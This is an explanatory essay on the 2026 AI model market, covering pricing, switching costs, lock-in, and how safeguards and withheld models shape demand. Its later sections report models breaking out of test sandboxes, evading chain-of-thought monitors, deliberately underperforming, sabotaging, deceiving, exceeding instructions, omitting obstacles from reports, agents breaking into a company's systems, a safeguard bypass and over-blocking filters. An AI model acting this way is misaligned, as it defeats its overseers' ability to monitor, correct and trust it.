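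The 2026 market for AI models fits two interpretations, which differ on where the market is heading. One is that buyers pay for capability wherever it matters and use cheap models for everything else. The other is that the leading models are now better at so little of the work that their advantage is losing its influence on what companies deploy.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes a strong case that buyers pay for capability. It argues that the price per token barely predicts the cost of a finished task, because an agent may repeat its steps many times and still fail. A more reliable model can be cheaper overall when each failure takes up a person's time. This would explain why customers kept paying Anthropic's premium even though they could easily have switched.

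The argument that the advantage is shrinking is based on how much work goes to weaker models. In one week in August 2026, the models that carried about 80% of OpenRouter's listed tokens scored 23% below the frontier on average and cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. Some of the growth is also going to systems that don't compete on general capability. TypeSafe AI's Jev, for example, does not write text but returns a structured decision for other software to use. Almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway tried it within a day of its launch, and models of this kind now receive nearly a third of the gateway's requests.

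Spending is a better guide than tokens to what buyers value, and until August it strongly supported the view that buyers pay for capability. Anthropic's lower share in October is limited evidence against that view, because it covers only one platform and two months.

Most of the models that gained spending were not the cheapest. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 won paid work at many times DeepSeek's price, and Astra won it at twice Sol's. Anthropic's customers seem to have gained more alternatives good enough for demanding work, so Anthropic could no longer charge as much for its lead. The conditional version of the adoption claim would work this way in a more crowded market. Capability still determines which models can compete for difficult work, but customers increasingly choose among those models on price.

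## Habit, defaults and switching costs

OpenRouter's and Vercel's customers can change models easily, but switching takes more effort for most people, who use AI through a chatbot app they already know or a supplier their employer chose. Economists have argued since the 1980s that when switching takes effort, a product with an early lead in users can keep that lead after a better product appears.

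### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the argument its standard form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call *increasing returns*. For example, a popular machine attracts more repairers and more makers of spare parts.

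Suppose that customers value the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 5, and that each previous adopter adds 2 to a technology's value. One possible run looks like this:

| Customer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Adopters of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
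| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 6 and 2 |

Customer 8 prefers B but chooses A, and every later customer also chooses A. Either technology wins the market once it leads by three adopters, which happens after nine customers on average. B could have won customer 8 by improving a little more than 1 point. After 30 customers, A leads by 28 to 2, and B would have to improve by more than 47 points to win even the customers who naturally prefer it.

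A technology that is better from the start can also lose. If everyone values B 2 points more than before, people who prefer A give up on it once B is two adopters ahead, while people who prefer B hold out until A is four ahead. The lead moves up or down by one at random, so A, the inferior technology, gets four ahead before B gets two ahead, and wins, with probability 2/(2 + 4), or one time in three.

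Lock-in depends on how much value other adopters can add. If other adopters could add at most 4 points in total, they could not outweigh the 5-point difference in the first example, and both technologies would survive. The model also has no owner of B who could sell it cheaply to the first customers in the hope of profiting later.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of lock-in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes designed the first commercially successful typewriter and arranged its letters partly to keep the metal arms that struck the paper from jamming. Later machines largely solved that problem, but by the 1890s typists were learning touch typing on QWERTY, and offices bought the machines that typists knew. In 1936 August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David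 cites US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched to the new layout.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had treated its two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining. Other studies found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of a few percent at best.

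Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if a better standard is worth far more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by arranging the switch, for example by retraining typists at a discount. Large losses from inferior standards should therefore be rare, and they found few clearly inferior standards that had lasted. In *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), they compared software's market shares with its magazine reviews and found that better-reviewed programs usually took over within a few years, as when Microsoft's Excel replaced Lotus 1-2-3. Microsoft also owned the operating system and sold Excel in a bundle, so quality may not have been the only reason for Excel's success.

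By their argument, a much worse product is unlikely to stay in use indefinitely, but a slightly worse one could.

### Chatbots and the capability index

Arthur's mechanism is probably weak for chatbots. Someone who asks for a recipe gains little from a stranger's use of the same service, although more users bring the developer money and data. A person's own past use matters more because it can create switching costs, such as the loss of saved conversations, stored preferences and a familiar layout.

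A user gains from switching only if the weekly benefit, multiplied by the number of weeks it lasts, exceeds the effort of switching. Suppose a stronger chatbot is worth $2 a week more to someone, and moving to it takes $20 worth of effort. If the stronger chatbot stays ahead for a year, the benefit is $104, so switching is worthwhile. If it stays ahead for only seven weeks, the benefit is $14, and it makes more sense to stay.

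The top place on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Meanwhile, ChatGPT kept growing. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report that collects OpenAI's figures, lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026.

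Other developers' user counts are harder to compare because each company counts differently.

| Service | Users | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | Autumn 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly users | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly users, the last total Meta gave that I know of | May 2025 |
| Claude | About 40 million | Customers, both consumers and businesses | November 2026 |

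Gemini's weekly user count must be below 1 billion, because its monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks. Gemini grew by about 54% in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT grew by about 50% over roughly the same period, from a base that was probably larger.

Claude's figure comes from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, against about $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI therefore trails Anthropic in revenue despite its large lead in chatbot users.

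One reply to the lock-in account is that OpenAI's models were seldom far behind, so its users had little reason to leave. The Artificial Analysis scores in Demirer and colleagues support this. GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 were each the top model for roughly a year, so ChatGPT won its first 100 million weekly users while OpenAI had the top model. Rivals' leads in 2024 were small and brief. OpenAI's o1 then raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5.

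DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 came closer to testing the effect of habit. R1 offered free step-by-step reasoning, which ChatGPT's free users did not have, and DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. ChatGPT still grew from 300 million weekly users in December to 400 million in February. But OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, within two weeks of R1's release, so DeepSeek's advantage was too brief to show whether habit alone would have kept them on ChatGPT.

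Many users may not have noticed the gap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical advice, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and programming only about 4%. Several chatbots are good enough for much of this work, as in the threshold model.

The people most likely to notice differences between chatbots often use several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people recruited mainly from technology forums in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and 53% at least three. Ratings of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable. It concludes that switching costs are negligible, but trying a second chatbot is much easier than abandoning the first.

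Their own results also show a sign of habit. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Familiarity could explain this, but so could selection, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it would have stopped using it.

### Placement in search, phones and office software

Google and Meta can put AI in front of people who never chose it. Gemini's assistant comes with many Android phones. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search engine, had more than a billion monthly users by July. In October, Google said it was merging AI Mode and its AI-written summaries with ordinary search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Anyone who searches may then count as a user of Google's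 AI, whatever they think of its quality.

Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that people use Meta AI mainly in WhatsApp. By contrast, Muse, Meta's separate AI agent, requires people to set up an account, and it had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada about two months after its launch.

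In an experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues asked American Google users to actively choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Others accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of them then wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. The results suggest that most of the Google users stayed with Google because they believed it was better without having tried the alternative, or didn't pay attention to which engine they were using, rather than because switching took effort.

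Placement in office software has had a weaker effect. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and Outlook, but in January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with about 450 million paid business seats for the office software. Copilot cost extra, so employers had to decide to buy it. AI in search may have spread much further because it was free and on by default, so people got it without having to choose it.

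ChatGPT grew to its present size mostly without default placement, although Apple added it to Siri in late 2024. Its main advantage was being first, and many people came to use its name for AI chatbots in general.

### Reasoning models and the return of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's model menu is a cleaner test, because users could switch to a stronger model without leaving the app. Before August 2025, the default was GPT-4o, which answered at once. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could instead pick a reasoning model such as o3, which was slower but did better on hard questions.

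GPT-5 replaced this menu with a router that sent harder questions to a reasoning model automatically. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that daily use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus users.

On a typical day before GPT-5, about 93% of Plus users did not use a stronger model that they had paid for. Some had no hard questions that day, some wanted fast answers and others were saving their limited allowance, so the figure doesn't measure how many were neglecting a model they would have liked. The rise in use after GPT-5 is also weak evidence about preferences, because OpenAI's router was by then making many of the choices. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free users automatically and made a fast model their default again. Serving reasoning models is expensive, and many users dislike waiting.

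When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from the menu, and many users complained that GPT-5 was colder and less pleasant to talk to. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus users within days. Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though he thought GPT-5 was better in most ways. He also said the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was. Some early complaints were therefore about a real fault.

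OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that those who had earlier asked for its return liked its warmth and wanted more time to move creative work. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users and about 59 million paying users that month. If the 0.1% refers to all users, at most about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day, equal to about 1.5% of the number of paying users.

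The figure may be small because most people came to prefer the newer models, or because they accepted the default, as the search users did. For those who stayed with GPT-4o, it may have been the better product because of its warmth, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Firms that use several models

Firms can compare models more systematically than individuals, but Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of those on Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model in any given month. The share using several grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most firms using several models still put over 90% of their June 2025 use on one, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. The researchers think most of the extra models were experiments.

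The blogger whoisnnamdi presents these figures in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* as describing OpenRouter's customers, but they come from Azure, where few firms used anything but OpenAI's models. A firm that ran GPT-4o on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would appear in Azure's records to use only one model. These records therefore understate how many firms buy from several developers, which may explain why surveys of large companies find so many with more than one supplier.

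By contrast, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that popular apps on OpenRouter relied on a mix of models. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with DeepSeek's models and others also in heavy use. But thousands of programmers use each tool and can choose their own model, so each programmer could always use the same model while the app as a whole uses many.

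OpenRouter, as quoted by whoisnnamdi, explains loyalty by what it calls the "Glass Slipper effect". Some valuable jobs are too hard for every existing model until a new release can do them, and the customer then builds its software around that model. This would reward being first to release a model that can do the job, since a rival would later need to offer more than an equally good model to win it.

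Fradkin notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers although Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a programming benchmark (72.9%, against 60.4%). The benchmark may have missed some of Claude's qualities, a caveat that also applies to the dominated choices Nagle and Yue counted. Fradkin also suggests that Claude's brand and its fit with particular coding tools kept people using it.

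### Which releases took users from rivals

Studies by Fradkin and by Demirer and colleagues looked at use in the weeks before and after major releases. They found that a stronger model rarely pulled users away from every weaker one, as it should if capability alone determined which models people use.

| Release | Maker's earlier models | Rivals' models | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (Azure) | Share of firms using them fell steeply | Hardly present | Replaced its predecessors |
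| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | No visible fall | No visible fall | New demand |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 fell almost one for one | Little change | Replaced its predecessor |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Little visible change | Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing | Perhaps took growth from rivals |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 fell by about as much as Claude 4 gained | Little change | Replaced its predecessor |
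| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Not examined | No change in trend | New demand |

The evidence from the two Claude releases is consistent with either loyalty or quality. Many customers stayed on Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 arrived at the same price, which suggests that switching takes some effort even within one model family, perhaps because developers had tuned their instructions to the older model.

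Token shares can mislead. Grok Code Fast 1 took a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. Google's and Anthropic's shares fell, mainly because the total had grown, since use of the leading models stayed on its previous trend. xAI had also made its model free in Roo Code, and programmers will give a free model work that they would not pay for.

Stable use of rival models is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Daily tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A model whose use stayed flat lost about four fifths of its share, and it might have gained some of the new work if newer models had not appeared. The comparisons also cover only about 20 days on each side of a release, which is too short to detect switching by firms that test for months first.

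None of these releases clearly took much existing work from a rival within weeks. The shifts between developers in 2026 were much larger and came with much lower prices.

### Moving costs when AI agents hold the data

Large savings can persuade firms to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Customers who don't switch may also benefit. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek's prices have anchored what Chinese providers charge since early 2025.

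AI may make switching easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people stay with a service mainly because moving their data, payments and settings is tedious, and that AI agents can do this work. This would end lock-in that comes only from the work of moving, but not lock-in based on trust, because an agent that copies a firm's customer records does not also gain its customers' trust.

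*Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that providers increasingly store an agent's memory and a customer's documents on their own systems, which makes leaving more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are an example. With permission, a dot can sign in to a user's accounts and pay for purchases, though the user confirms each payment. If the user left, a new agent would need those permissions again and wouldn't yet know the user. OpenAI also turns dots on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan.

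Economists who study switching costs expect companies to charge little while they attract customers and more once those customers find it hard to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) extends this reasoning to safety. A customer who discovers that an AI system is harmful has little influence over the developer if leaving is too hard, so the developer has less reason to fix the system. But switching costs could also help a developer keep its customers when it adds a safeguard.

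## Safety costs and models withheld from release

A safeguard's burden on customers also affects how many of them a developer keeps. The burden of making a system safer, called the *alignment tax*, includes money and time as well as lost performance. It falls on a developer when more tests delay a release, for example, and on a customer when a filter blocks a harmless request. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished persuading people to accept the tax from finding methods that reduce it. If the tax falls to zero, the safer system is as good and as cheap as the alternative, and its developer has no competitive reason to remove the safeguard.

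### When buyers choose the safer system

A self-interested buyer will choose a safer but weaker system if the losses it avoids, plus any gain in trust, are worth more than the lost performance. The avoided losses equal the reduction in the number of harmful incidents multiplied by what each one costs the buyer in repairs, fines and lost business.

Suppose an insurer wants software to process 100,000 claims a year and saves $5 on each claim that needs no staff time. System A completes 90% of claims unaided. System B completes 86%, because it stops to ask whenever it may lack permission to act. B's caution means staff handle 4,000 more claims, which costs the insurer $20,000 a year. But A causes about four serious incidents a year, such as sending one customer's medical records to another, while B causes one.

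| Situation | Insurer's cost per incident | Losses B avoids | Gain in trust | Better choice for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer bears the full cost | $10,000 | $30,000 | – | B, by $10,000 |
| Customers bear half of it | $5,000 | $15,000 | – | A, by $5,000 |
| Customers bear half, and a regulator adds a $2,000 fine | $7,000 | $21,000 | – | B, by $1,000 |
| Customers bear half, and a client worth $8,000 a year insists on B | $5,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | B, by $3,000 |

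The second row shows how an insurer in this market can choose the wrong system. B is still better for the insurer and its customers combined, but the insurer doesn't choose it because the customers pay for half the damage.

The insurer may also fail to notice the benefit of the safer system unless it trusts the developer or an outside tester. A trial on 1,000 claims would usually show that A completes more of them, but there is about a 96% chance that A would cause no serious incidents during the trial, so it would look better and just as safe.

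### Training on human preferences

The race model described earlier assumes that every precaution lowers a team's score, but training on human preferences is the best-known case of a safety method making a product more attractive. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text and often failed to do what people asked. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

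Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with extra training, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, not counting the contractors' work. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" calls this loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the extra training removed much of the loss.

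OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022, and other chatbot developers adopted versions of it. Customers wanted a model that did as they asked, so developers needed no persuading to spend money on this kind of alignment.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on ratings rewards whatever raters approve of, so it can make a model safer in ways that users notice and want. It helps much less with safeguards that protect other people, since someone trying to break into a hospital's computers does not prefer a model that refuses.

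Businesses want software agents that respect limits, and here safety and capability have recently improved together. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and the November model, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 was also roughly twice as good as 5.1 at finding flaws in the Firefox browser, according to an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in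 real use harder to predict, so the 3.1% figure may understate how often it would break out.

### Interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that, for many important decisions, a model people can read can be as accurate as one they can't. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

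One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues trained a model that can be written in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

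Rudin also argues that this should happen often, because when many different models predict almost equally well on a dataset, at least one of them is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists. Finding one can be computationally hard and usually takes more of an expert's time. That extra work is part of the tax even when accuracy is equal.

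She also objects to the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding software that explains it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. Lenders know this problem because they have to give refused applicants their reasons.

The evidence that readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is good for tabular data, apart from exceptions such as the credit data discussed earlier, and weak elsewhere. No readable model comes near a large neural network at translating a page or writing a program. Even an equally accurate readable model may not be adopted. A company can charge courts for a secret formula, whereas anyone could copy Rudin's rules onto a card, so the seller has a reason to prefer the opaque product even if the buyer does not.

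### The dispute over 30-day data retention

Buyers of language models face a different choice, between capability and privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. An attacker could, for instance, split a break-in into steps that each look like ordinary programming.

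Many companies had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. They could keep using older Claude models on those terms, but had to give up the terms wherever staff had access to the new models. The most capable Claude model was therefore not automatically the best one to buy for a firm with strict confidentiality duties.

Rivals saw Anthropic's requirement for data logs as an opportunity. On 19 August OpenAI described a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, without storing the conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data on infrastructure the customers control, according to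 The Stack, a technology news site.

Anthropic then offered eligible customers the option to use the Fable models without data retention, for their own internal applications, until the new system is ready. This only partly reversed the policy. In late November the 30-day minimum was still the default, and the filters that check requests as they arrive applied to all customers, including those with the exemption. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, however, presents the change as a full reversal after pressure from large companies.

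The dispute supports both sides of the argument about competition. Customers' objections weakened a safeguard, at least for a while. But both developers responded mainly by trying to get the same protection with less loss of privacy, which is Christiano's second response. Customers can't judge whether the replacement catches as much misuse, and attackers will test it before anyone publishes results.

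### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*. Developers can have a second system read these steps and raise an alarm if they show the model planning to cheat or exceed its instructions. A model that hides such plans is less *monitorable*.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught, and it could sometimes complete a sabotage task undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may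 be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Astra also behaved better than Sol by OpenAI's measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That lower count is less reassuring because Astra is also better at avoiding flags, although most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed it to evade. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute, The Stack reported.

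The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, did not reverse the trend. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reports that in some tests the model evades this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also records more signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated.

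None of this visibly deterred buyers, and Astra quickly won spending on Vercel's gateway. That is unsurprising, because a customer gets the same spreadsheet whether or not a monitor could have read the model's reasoning. Like the incidents in the insurer's trial, the loss of monitorability does not show up in benchmarks or bills. OpenAI has not established why monitorability is falling, so competition has not been shown to be the cause. To compensate for the decline, the company now runs misalignment monitoring on every external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

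### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Developers limit access to some models because of how capable they are. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that the model's hacking abilities were too powerful for a broad release, and that limiting access would give organisations time to strengthen their defences (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026).

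Anthropic released the next generation as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which launched on 9 June and share the same underlying model. Fable has filters against dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer filters and went to a small number of trusted partners. The arrangement has continued through version 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Both 5.2 products cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

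Access to Mythos has widened since April. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can now apply for it through two verification programmes. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining either programme.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement with GPT-6 Astra through a different process. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model a Critical rating on 1 September, the first for any OpenAI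 model. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

The rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release work. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after a July incident in which its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

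OpenAI made Astra widely available in September but restricted access to some of its abilities. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes the company as saying that defenders can use the public version to review and patch code, but that this version refuses to create working demonstrations of attacks. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

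OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. A software company whose agent works overnight might reasonably prefer a weaker model that finishes the task.

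A Critical rating does not keep a model scarce or expensive. In late October, eight weeks after this level of capability had justified special handling, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the same rating, to paying ChatGPT users and developers at the price of a mid-range model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra has the protections built for Astra and is priced at $1 per million input tokens, a tenth of Astra's price.

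### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Government orders can also lead developers to withdraw models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

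The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their method got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was, saying that several less capable models found the same flaws, that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and that the method unlocked none of the abilities it reserves for Mythos. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome of these tests, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

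According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company also argued that no advanced model resists every carefully designed prompt, so withdrawing a model after each isolated bypass would make it extremely difficult for anyone to release one. It proposed a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses, based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

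Lutnick's department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the risks, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

Fable returned with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If the filter catches a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also stop more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. It had already set Fable 5's filters to block a wider range of probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch, which it considered a necessary tradeoff for offering the model's other abilities to the public.

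In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a 60% fall in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If outside testing confirms this, the reduction is a good example of a developer keeping a safeguard while making it less restrictive for customers. The change came about five months after the first Fable release. Until then, customers with legitimate security work had to accept answers from a weaker model or apply for Mythos.

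### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the successor to GPT-6 Astra and held back the whole model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it said that the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

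OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token but withheld the stronger version of 6.1. It recommended both Sol and Astra, its month-old flagship, for the hardest coding work. During that period, customers could not deploy the most capable system OpenAI had built, for reasons unrelated to price or demand.

Jackson approves of the decision but thinks a private company should not make it, since the next company might decide differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 50 days after the news of the cancellation. OpenAI says the new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports, a problem similar to one of the reasons OpenAI gave for withholding 6.1.

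### Exclusion by governments

Buyers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance or safeguards. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, saying the company had given inadequate answers about its handling of personal data. The same month, the governor of Texas banned it from state employees' official devices. Australia's federal government banned it from its own devices in early February, citing security risks.

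These bans covered only an app or government equipment, so a private company could still run the open-weight version of DeepSeek's models on its own servers without sending data to China. This helps explain how Chinese models could account for most of OpenRouter's traffic while public agencies and cautious firms such as AT&T avoided them or hesitated to use them.

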